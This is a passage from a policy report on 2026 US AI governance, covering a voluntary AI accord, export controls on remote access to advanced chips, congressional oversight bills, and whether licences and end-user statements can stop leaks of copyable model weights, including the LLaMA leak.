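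President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is one page long and entirely voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, to have an internal team check those controls, to hire an independent auditor, and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. The president called this "self-policing". (He also told federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

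The Accord covers how companies supervise themselves, and none of its four controls gives the government a say in whether a model goes on sale. An auditor's report under the Accord could still help a future review by giving officials evidence that does not come from the developer alone. The text mentions legislation only as something that may make sense "over time". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which carries a legal risk because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

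On 4 October, the president announced an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills that would replace these arrangements.

### How the episode measures up as a process

In a fair procedure, the government tells a company what rule applies, warns it before acting, decides by a known date, explains the decision and offers a way to challenge it. The American measures of 2026 did poorly on nearly all of these.

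| | Letter to Anthropic | GPT-5.6 preview | Voluntary review under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | About 90 minutes to comply | A request before launch | The developer decides whether to take part |
| Published standard | None | None | None; the test is classified and the framework secret |
| Deadline for officials | None | None | Up to 30 days before release to partners, none after that |
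| Reason | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, without evidence | No public finding | Officials may share test results with the developer |
| Challenge | Licence application, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds | None, because OpenAI agreed | None; the order creates no enforceable rights |

Whether Anthropic had any earlier warning is disputed. The administration complained that the company had failed to respond seriously, which implies that someone had raised the matter before the letter arrived, but a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration contacted the company on 12 June itself. Officials did not first set a short written deadline for fixing the bypass. Anthropic produced a working classifier within 18 days of the letter, so a deadline of two or three weeks might have achieved the same result without a shutdown.

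Other departments did not have to agree either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the letter had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global (2026)). The House members had pointed to the 2018 Act's process of consultation and public notice for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler may be right about the law, since the Act also allows interim controls. The result is still odd, because if Anthropic had applied for a licence to serve one Canadian customer, other departments could have reviewed the application, but Commerce could cut off every foreign customer without consulting them.

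Critics on the left and right describe these events as licensing without a licensing law. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the supposedly voluntary order had set up an involuntary approval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the arrangement de facto licensing. It warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse the other, although it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

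The charge fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's, even though OpenAI lost much less. Commerce cited a statute in its letter to Anthropic, so that dispute is about whether export law covers hosted access and whether the evidence justified using it. In OpenAI's case, the government appears to have cited no statute. It made a request two weeks after shutting down a competitor's models, and few companies would have risked refusing. A writer for Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any mandatory preclearance not authorized by statute. But courts can act only if someone sues, and a company that has agreed to a request has little to sue over.

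The developers accept more government power than the critics' language might suggest. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It objected to blocking a model over one narrow bypass, arguing that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied it to everyone. OpenAI asked for a process predictable enough to plan for.

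Anthropic has also proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same, and high on ease of use, because it needed little more than a request to fix some code. Officials should not simply adopt a scale that developers wrote to judge their own failures, but a published version scored by government testers would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June.

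Secrecy is easier to defend for the hacking test than for the timetable. Tech Policy Press points out that the GPT-5.6 case left open when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. The White House could publish rules on all three points without revealing the test questions. Tech Policy Press also argues that a model should be free to go on sale if officials miss the deadline, a default that would suit hosted models but not published weights.

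## Controlling access to computing power

An authority that cannot stop a transfer of weights can still try to control the chips needed to run them. Officials can count chips, but they cannot count copies of a file. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chip rentals.

### What it takes to run a large model

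Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 rented Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.56 terabytes in all. Loading the weights leaves about a terabyte for the conversations in progress. At Hyperstack's price of two dollars per chip per hour, running all 32 chips continuously costs about $46,000 a month, which a spy agency or a well-funded criminal gang could afford.

Serving the public takes far more computing power. If one such group can answer 200 people at once, a service with a million simultaneous users would need 5,000 groups, or 160,000 chips, at $320,000 an hour. The figure of 200 is a guess, but even at 1,000 people per group, the service would need 32,000 chips. Control over chips can therefore limit how many people use a stolen model and slow the training of a new model. It does much less to stop a single user who wants to break into one network.

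### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly say whether that included renting the chips' computing power to a Chinese company. The National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of the most advanced chips, and that data centres in the region sold computing power to Chinese customers.

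The interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this business. It also removed the old control on weights. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale takes that as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue it.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

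TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832.

| Nvidia hardware | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

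The threshold applies to the computing power that covered companies receive, whatever the size of the data centre. An operator with 50,000 H100s needs no licence under this control if it rents only 700 of them to Chinese-owned customers. With 757 H100s, a Chinese company could run 23 copies of Kimi K3 in Hyperstack's configuration. Training a frontier model would be much harder, since 757 H100s would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

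An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several of its own sites. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if they are connected only digitally. A customer that rented 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers would seem to stay under the threshold, unless BIS treated the providers' sites as linked.

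The National Law Review points out that the text also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. Another exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops, that only rank or suggest products and content. An operator relying on this exception has to report the arrangement to BIS.

The restriction can apply even when the customer has no Chinese owner. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the restriction applies to computing power used to train or supply models for covered companies. If a Singaporean firm planned to train a model on 1,000 H100s and deliver it to a company in Shenzhen, a supplier that knew of the plan would need a licence before providing the chips. This is the closest the rule comes to controlling a transfer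 of weights.

Suppliers have to look beyond their own customers to show that they did not know of a prohibited use. BIS expects a chip seller to collect and keep evidence of how a data centre that buys its chips screens the companies renting from it, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those companies. Suppliers that ship without a licence must also warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one.

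Separate rules require a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion (buyers passing chips on to prohibited users). BIS can add more countries. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, due on the first business day of the following month, according to the National Law Review.

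Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not define "significant" in this provision or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. "Significant" most likely refers to the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

### A data centre that crosses the threshold after purchase

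Suppose a Japanese company bought 2,000 H200 chips in 2025 for a data centre near Osaka. In January 2027 it rents 500 of them to a games company in Shenzhen. In March the German subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker asks for 300 more.

| Chips for covered companies | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7,916,000 | No |
| 500 + 300 | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 500 + 257 | 11,984,824 | No |

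The German company counts because its ultimate parent is Chinese. If the operator accepts the full order, BIS treats the new use of the chips as a transfer within Japan, even though no chip leaves its rack. The operator then needs a licence before it provides the extra access, even if another firm imported the chips. To avoid needing a licence, it could offer the carmaker 257 chips or end part of the games company's contract. Moving some of the work to a linked site in Nagoya would not remove the requirement.

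The change also affects later purchases. If the operator orders another 400 chips, the supplier has to ask about the operator's customers and, if the operator answers truthfully, would learn that some are Chinese-owned. Without a new order, BIS depends heavily on the operator to notice that it has crossed the line, because a new rental contract produces no shipment or customs declaration.

### Evidence on enforcement

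The rule had an effect within days. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease B300 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Below the threshold, Moonshot could have rented at most 222 of these chips from one provider. For 222 chips, the contract would have cost about $676,000 a chip, many times the purchase price, so the deal was almost certainly well above the threshold.

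The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and large Nvidia customer, is less encouraging. US officials began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted chips to China. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list the next month. According to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise, the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the Commerce agents working on it. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

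On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them US-controlled items, and BIS will probably refuse it. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. About two weeks before the listing, news broke of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). China calls the accusation groundless, and Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. The listing restricts new supplies but does not recover chips that have already gone elsewhere.

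Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, pointed out that Commerce had left out the footnote that extends such listings to foreign-made goods. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. Commerce replied that a separate rule covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* describes the rule the same way. The omission therefore probably matters only for weaker chips.

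Commerce was approving legal sales while it investigated diversion. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences case by case for Chinese buyers of chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November show that chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that BIS approved 879,868 of them, including chips for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

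None of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "very few shipments", according to the South China Morning Post, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. The approvals therefore show what officials would permit, not what reached China. If all the approved chips had been H200s and had arrived, they would have provided about 1,160 times the computing power at which remote access now requires a licence.

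Smuggling is much harder to measure because smugglers leave few records. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. If the middle figure is right and the chips matched the H100, they could run more than 4,000 copies of Kimi K3.

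### Checking where chips are

Customs officers seldom see a chip again after it leaves the country. One way to check its location later is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 500 kilometres away.

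If an operator in Singapore secretly sent a chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the chip would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Its new owner could make it seem farther away by delaying replies, but could not make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because another machine near the server could then answer instead. A slow network can make an honest operator look suspicious.

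The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that such tracking was untested and might be infeasible. But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The Bloomberg reporter Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the software can track the location of processors for US government audits.

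Nvidia's requirement makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, but a smuggler has no reason to keep the software running. A chip that stops reporting would at least give Nvidia a reason to ask questions. The requirement also depends on a company that profits from selling the chips. More importantly, a chip's location doesn't show who is using its computing power. A chip in Malaysia can report its position correctly while it trains a model for a company in Beijing, so location checks can supplement customer checks but not replace them.

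Host governments can also help. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two could reveal a site that has imported far more chips than its power use suggests it is running.

### Notice to Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act would add a notice-and-objection process to chip licensing. Under the House version, Commerce would have to send Congress each proposed licence for advanced AI chips going to China and certain other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to block it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says this copies the oversight of arms sales in place since 1976. Exporters would still need Commerce to approve a licence, which would then go ahead unless Congress blocked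 it.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), proposed in June by Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would require each notice to include the licence application, the number of chips, the end user and the licence conditions. Commerce would also have to certify that the sale had enforceable safeguards against military or surveillance use and would not reduce the supply of chips for American buyers. The text would cancel existing licences for such exports. Between 10 July and 7 September the notice period would rise to 60 days, but the deadline for blocking a licence would stay at 30 days, so Congress would have no more time to act.

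The power to block a sale is limited because Congress would have to enact a joint resolution, which the President can veto, and the President's own Commerce Department would have proposed the licence. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The notice may matter more, because committees would learn of a sale before approval. In 2026 the public learned of the 879,868 approved chips only months after their approval, when Mast used a special legal power to release the records.

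Even this limited power may not survive. The Senate put its own version into the annual defence bill in July. Senator Jim Banks's summary, reprinted in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), lists certifications to Congress, a ban on blanket licences and an 18-month ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries, but no vote to block a licence. In April, FDD Action (2026) had described the bill as requiring Commerce to notify Congress 30 days before an approval, and also mentioned no such vote.

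By 4 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act into the final defence bill, according to Eastland, but they had not released the text. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China, while Lau and colleagues describe the revised ban as permanent. Neither account mentions a power to disapprove individual licences, so the final bill probably omits it. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the President must sign it.

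### Objections to the controls

The most basic objection, which lawyers have raised, is that BIS may lack authority over a service that its own advice long placed outside the rules. BIS now calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument is reasonable for new sales, because export officials commonly set conditions on how a buyer may use a controlled item. It is weaker for chips that operators bought before the rule existed, especially because BIS treats a new rental contract as a transfer of the hardware.

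BIS also says that its 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips to a data centre if a covered company would use more than half of the computing power, and that companies in breach should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about earlier deployments contestable. Companies that relied on the old advice have a good case for leniency, whatever a court decides. The AI OVERWATCH Act could settle much of the argument about future rentals, because its revised text also covers Chinese firms' remote access to chips abroad.

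Operators also object to the burden. The threshold is less than half of the 26,900,000 TPP that one customer could have bought each year without a licence under the 2025 Diffusion Rule. Since small rentals by customers with the same owner can add up to the threshold, a cloud company with hundreds of customers has to investigate who owns each of them. BIS could ignore customers that rent fewer than 16 H100s, for example, without weakening the rule much, because a company would need about 50 shell firms to reach the threshold that way. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

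Chipmakers and some conservatives warn that buyers will turn to Chinese chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the chip bills to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. The author, who voted for that law, says it led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts and take business from US companies. The article adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

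The satellite comparison is a good reason for caution about controls that apply to every customer. The remote-access threshold is narrower, because it does not require a licence for American chips sold to a data centre with no covered customers. The five-country requirement is closer to the satellite law, because it affects local companies in Brazil and Malaysia even if they serve no one in China.

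Supporters of the controls reply that China cannot yet make enough good chips. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that Chinese factories could not make Huawei's 910C chip at scale without illegal production abroad. Huawei's output has grown since, but American companies sought permission to sell 3.4 million chips to China in six months, nearly six times the number Huawei shipped there in the first half of 2026. Some of those requests may have been speculative, and chips can differ greatly in speed, but the gap suggests that Chinese buyers still wanted far more computing power than Huawei could supply.

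## What licences and end-user statements can do for files that can be copied

Controls on chips depend heavily on paperwork. A data centre states who its customers are, the supplier keeps the statement, and BIS can punish anyone who lies. A licence for model weights would rely on the same kinds of documents, but violations would be harder to detect because a copied file, unlike a smuggled chip, does not go missing from its original location.

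### The papers behind a transfer

Suppose a US rule again requires a licence for weights, and a developer gets one to send a readable copy of its model to a bank in São Paulo. The licence's conditions include keeping the file at one site and letting only ten employees open it. The bank signs an end-user statement, promising to use the model for certain purposes and not to pass it on. On delivery, both sides sign a record of the date, the recipient and the file's hash. An auditor visits each year and reports on the locks, the access logs and the staff list. When the contract ends, a bank officer signs a certificate stating that the bank has destroyed every copy.

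A dishonest employee at the bank could still copy the file in an afternoon, but the documents make someone answerable afterwards. If the model appears on a criminal forum, the delivery record shows that the bank had it, and the end-user statement names the officer who made the promise. If the promise was a lie, prosecutors can charge that officer even if they never learn who took the copy. Investigators can also start with one building and ten access logs.

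Delivery records become less useful for tracing a leak as the number of recipients grows. If 50 banks hold copies, any of them could be the source, unless the developer has hidden a different mark in each copy. The audit report is also limited, because the auditor can inspect only the systems that the bank discloses.

### What a holder can prove

A matching hash shows that the file an inspector is checking is identical to the one the developer sent. It gives no information about other copies. It is also not much use for finding stray copies online, because a thief can change the hash by altering a single weight, and the model will work almost as well.

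The developer can also test whether the bank still has the file. It sends the bank a fresh random number and asks for the hash of the number and the file together. The bank can compute the right answer only if it has access to the whole file. No such test exists for deletion, because a bank that has kept a copy can give a wrong answer.

Having an inspector watch an officer wipe a disk doesn't solve the problem either, because the file may survive on a backup tape or a portable drive in someone's desk. The officer may not know about the backup, so even an honest certificate can be wrong. A more useful certificate would list every device that ever held the file and attach the copying logs. Inspectors could check those entries, and finding an unlisted device would be evidence against the bank, but they still could not confirm that the list was complete.

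### Arms, chips and weights

End-user statements come from the trade in physical goods, especially arms, and there inspectors have several advantages that they lose with weights.

| | Arms | Chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count them? | Yes, by serial number | Yes, by serial number | Only the copies the holder shows them |
| Does a diversion leave a gap? | Yes, an empty crate | Yes, an empty slot in a rack | No |
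| Can inspectors locate them? | By visiting the depot | By visiting, or by timing the chip's replies | Only while the file is on machines they can examine |
| Do they wear out? | Yes; a missile works once and vehicles need parts | Slowly, and newer chips overtake them | No, although newer models overtake them |
| Can the supplier take them back? | Yes, if it can reach them | Yes, if it can reach them | It can collect a disk, but cannot know whether other copies exist |

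Even for arms, inspections work less well than the table might suggest. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes how the United States monitors weapons it supplies to foreign governments. Recipients sign an agreement that restricts how they use and transfer the weapons and sets rules for storing them. For the most sensitive items, US officials visit every year to assess security and check the inventory by serial number. One official said that he always examined the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, looked for signs of tampering. During another count, an official found that some night vision devices were missing.

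These checks find problems, but the government is slow to act on them. In February 2025 the Defense Department's tracker listed 158 possible violations, 53 of them still under investigation. The State Department had known about 23 of those 53 for more than three years. It had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019. In one case the tracker held the serial number of an anti-tank missile that an adversary had obtained, yet the responsible official told GAO that he had not investigated. The government also approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to 12 countries while it was investigating incidents involving them.

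GAO also found in 2022 that the monitoring was not designed to detect misuse by the rightful holder. That would be a problem for weights too, since a bank could keep its copy where it promised and still use it to attack a competitor.

More inspectors do help. Early Pentagon reviews criticised the tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine, but The Intercept (2025) reports that later reviews found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its checks. Ukraine was at war and had strong reasons to cooperate.

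The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for arms that companies sell under licence. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officials closed more than 350 checks in fiscal year 2025 and judged 27 per cent unfavourable. Officials use a watch list to help choose which sales to check, so this figure does not mean that buyers divert a quarter of American arms exports. The most common reason for an unfavourable result was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 20 cases officials could not confirm the order or the receipt of the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign company existed.

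Officials can learn much of this before a shipment leaves, and for weights that is the best time to check. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, but only 54 took place before shipment. The rest verified goods after delivery. Checking after delivery makes sense for machine tools, because an inspector can see whether the machine is still there. For weights, a later visit can confirm that the building is secure and that the buyer still has a copy, but it cannot show that nobody else has one. A licensing office for weights should therefore put most of its inspectors' time into checks before delivery.

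### Fifty holders

Suppose a supplier has 50 customers, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of letting the goods reach someone who should not have them, through dishonesty or carelessness. These figures are invented, because a real rate can't be calculated from the arms data. The 158 incidents range from missing missiles to poor storage, and nobody knows how many diversions went unnoticed.

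If each customer holds 20 missiles, the supplier has 1,000 in the field and should expect to lose about 20 a year, or 2 per cent of the stock. It would lose all 1,000 only if every customer failed in the same year.

With weights, each customer holds the whole model, so one failure is enough for a full copy to escape. Each of the 50 customers has a 0.98 chance of getting through the year without a leak, so the chance that all of them do is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. That leaves a 64 per cent chance that at least one copy escapes. The customers are as trustworthy as in the missile example, and the expected number of failures is again one, but the developer loses control over the model in a single failure, whereas the missile supplier loses a fiftieth of its stock.

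Fewer customers or safer customers both reduce the risk.

| Holders | Yearly chance for each | At least one leak in six months | In one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 2% | 4% | 18% |

Cutting the number of holders from 50 to ten reduces the yearly risk to 18 per cent. To get the same result with 50 holders, the developer would have to cut each holder's risk to a fifth, which a signed promise and an annual audit are unlikely to achieve. It is usually easier to give 40 of the 50 hosted access instead of the weights.

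The six-month column matters because a frontier model does not stay ahead for long. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models in the UK's cyber tests, so a leak after a year may give criminals little that they could not already download. Documents that only delay a leak can therefore be worth having. But a 40 per cent chance of a leak within six months is high if the model is very dangerous.

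The calculation assumes that the customers' risks are independent. If all 50 instead used the same storage software, and the only danger was a 2 per cent yearly chance of thieves finding a flaw in it, either every copy would leak or none would. The yearly chance of a leak would then be just 2 per cent. This would be an improvement for weights, because the first leak causes most of the damage, but it would be terrible for missiles, since one flaw could empty every depot.

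In practice, customers face both independent and shared risks. If a shared flaw adds a 5 per cent yearly chance to each customer's own 2 per cent risk, the overall yearly risk is 65 per cent with 50 holders and 22 per cent with ten. With a single holder it would still be about 7 per cent, mostly from the shared flaw. A developer with few recipients therefore gains more from fixing the software those recipients share than from dropping another recipient.

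Customers are also unlikely to be equally risky. Suppose 49 customers each have a 1 per cent chance of a leak and one has a 51 per cent chance. The average is still 2 per cent, and the chance of at least one leak is 70 per cent. Refusing the riskiest customer cuts that to 39 per cent. This is the best argument for careful questions before a transfer, since an applicant that won't name its owners or let an inspector in may well be the high-risk customer.

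### Encryption software in the 1990s

The United States has tried to license the spread of copyable files before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a munition, and anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. Officials worried that foreign armies, terrorists and criminals would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies.

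Posting a program on the internet could count as an export because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, whose lawsuit tested whether code is speech, therefore had to ask whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a student. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the State Department at first said he needed a licence for the program, his instructions in English and his academic paper, but later dropped its claim over the paper.

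In 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. Under the new rules, exporters needed a licence to send source code abroad on a floppy disk but not in a printed book. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. That concern proved justified in 1997, when volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt it from books that had left the United States legally. PGP's original author, Phil Zimmermann, had been under criminal investigation for publishing encryption software online until prosecutors dropped the case without charges in 1996.

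The controls had much more effect on companies. Netscape, for example, offered a web browser with strong encryption in the United States and a weaker version abroad, with 40-bit keys that an attacker with enough computers could break by trying every possible key. So the licences held back firms that had lawyers, and sales to protect, while anyone abroad could get strong encryption free. CEPA, a think tank, quotes a verdict that the controls left innocent users abroad less secure "with little evidence that they were actually achieving their stated goals".

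Bernstein's lawsuit ended without a final ruling on the old rules because the government loosened them first. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000.

The new rules show how much control the government thought it could keep. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), anyone could post open-source encryption code without review, as long as they told the government the web address or sent a copy by the time of posting. People who later used the code did not have to notify the government. The Bureau also agreed that posting code for anyone to download did not count as knowing about a forbidden export. The remaining paperwork for free software was an e-mail like KSSL's *BXA Notification* (2000), sent that August, which announced that encryption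 code was available at a certain address. Commercial products still faced a heavier procedure. In June 2002 the Bureau, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), allowed stronger mass-market encryption to go to most countries without a licence after a 30-day review.

Critics of controls on AI software often cite this history, and *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that many such controls would be ineffective. The comparison is fair for weights that a developer wants to publish, but weaker for closed models. A competent programmer could rewrite Snuffle from Bernstein's paper, whereas rebuilding a frontier model takes a new training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Printing the file to get around the controls would not work either, since Kimi K3's would fill more than 600 million pages. Most importantly, Bernstein and Zimmermann wanted people to have their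 programs, but a company that sells access to a closed model wants to keep the file to itself. Until the first copy gets out, a licensing office would therefore be working with the owner's interests.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta lost control of a model in this way in 2023. On 24 February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, which it would share under a licence that allowed only noncommercial research. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it would decide case by case which academics, public bodies and research laboratories could have the models. Approved researchers received the weights themselves.

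Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that someone posted a link to the models on the forum 4chan on 3 March. The link was a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Some forum members soon said they were running the models on their own machines. Computing called it the first time a major technology company's confidential AI model had leaked to the public.

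Meta then sent removal requests to hosting sites. In *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, an agent for Meta told GitHub, a code-sharing site, that a project there was helping people download LLaMA. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 linked copies of the project. Meta also asked GitHub to confirm in writing that it had removed access, which is the closest equivalent in this case to a certificate of deletion. GitHub could do this for its own site, but it could not confirm that people who had already downloaded the files had deleted them. In *Legal issue(s)*, the Hugging Face staff member osanseviero told users that Meta had requested the removal of a page there too. These requests relied on copyright, which may not protect weights at all because an algorithm, not a human author, produces them.

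In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what takedown notices it had sent (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). A company that keeps good records can answer such questions in a day, and an investigator could use the answers to draw up a list of suspects. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered alternatives, such as an API or a restricted environment that Meta would provide. Either could have let researchers work without receiving the file.

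LLaMA leaked much faster than the 50-holder example would predict. With 50 holders and a 2 per cent yearly risk each, the chance of a leak in any one week is only about 2 per cent. For an even chance of a leak within a week, Meta would have needed roughly 1,800 holders at that risk. Meta may have approved very many people, or each may have been far more likely than 2 per cent a year to pass the model on. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, because LLaMA was not an especially dangerous model, many researchers believed in sharing models, and someone who posted it anonymously risked little by breaking a noncommercial licence. One leak cannot settle the question, but it suggests that passing a check for being a real researcher is weak evidence that someone will keep a file secret.

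### Where the documents still work

The case for licences and end-user statements is strongest when the holder is a company with a lot to lose. BIS fined the software company Cadence $95 million in 2025 for exporting chip-design software and hardware to Chinese organisations on its Entity List. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. Its investigations also led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025. Penalties like these give a cloud company or bank good reason to obey its licence and spend money on security. But part of what Cadence exported was software, and the fine could not ensure that the Chinese users had no copies left.

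Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose someone offers a company $10 million for a copy of the weights, and the penalty would be $252 million. If the company expects a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is about $25 million, more than the offer. At 2 per cent it is about $5 million, and the deal is profitable. The break-even point is about 4 per cent. An inventory check can expose an arms dealer who has passed on goods, but not a company that has copied a weights file, so the same fine deters the company less. To deter equally, fines for passing on weights would need to be larger than those for missing goods, or developers would need better ways to trace a leaked copy.

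Licences and end-user statements can slow the spread of a model even after it leaks. Large websites respond to takedown requests, and a company that built a product on stolen weights would risk a lawsuit with every sale. The law can therefore keep a leaked model away from most businesses, but not from people who never intended to sell anything openly, including the criminals and spies who prompted the controls. Like chip controls, these legal measures help much more against mass misuse by ordinary people than against a single hacking group.

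Some holders have little reason to fear a penalty. A foreign intelligence service would ignore an American fine, and a start-up about to go bankrupt couldn't pay one. A buyer may also be a front. Prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. If that is true, the named buyers were not the real ones, even though inspectors could count the servers. Copies of a file are harder to count.

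Licences and end-user statements are even less effective at deterring theft from an honest holder. A bank could sign its end-user statement truthfully, follow every condition and still have the weights stolen by a hacker or one of its own administrators. Punishing the bank might make other banks more careful, but it wouldn't stop the thief from using the copy. A developer that can't accept this risk has to keep the weights on its own machines or rely on hardware that keeps them encrypted, so that the recipient never holds a readable file.

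## Storing weights so that access can be withdrawn
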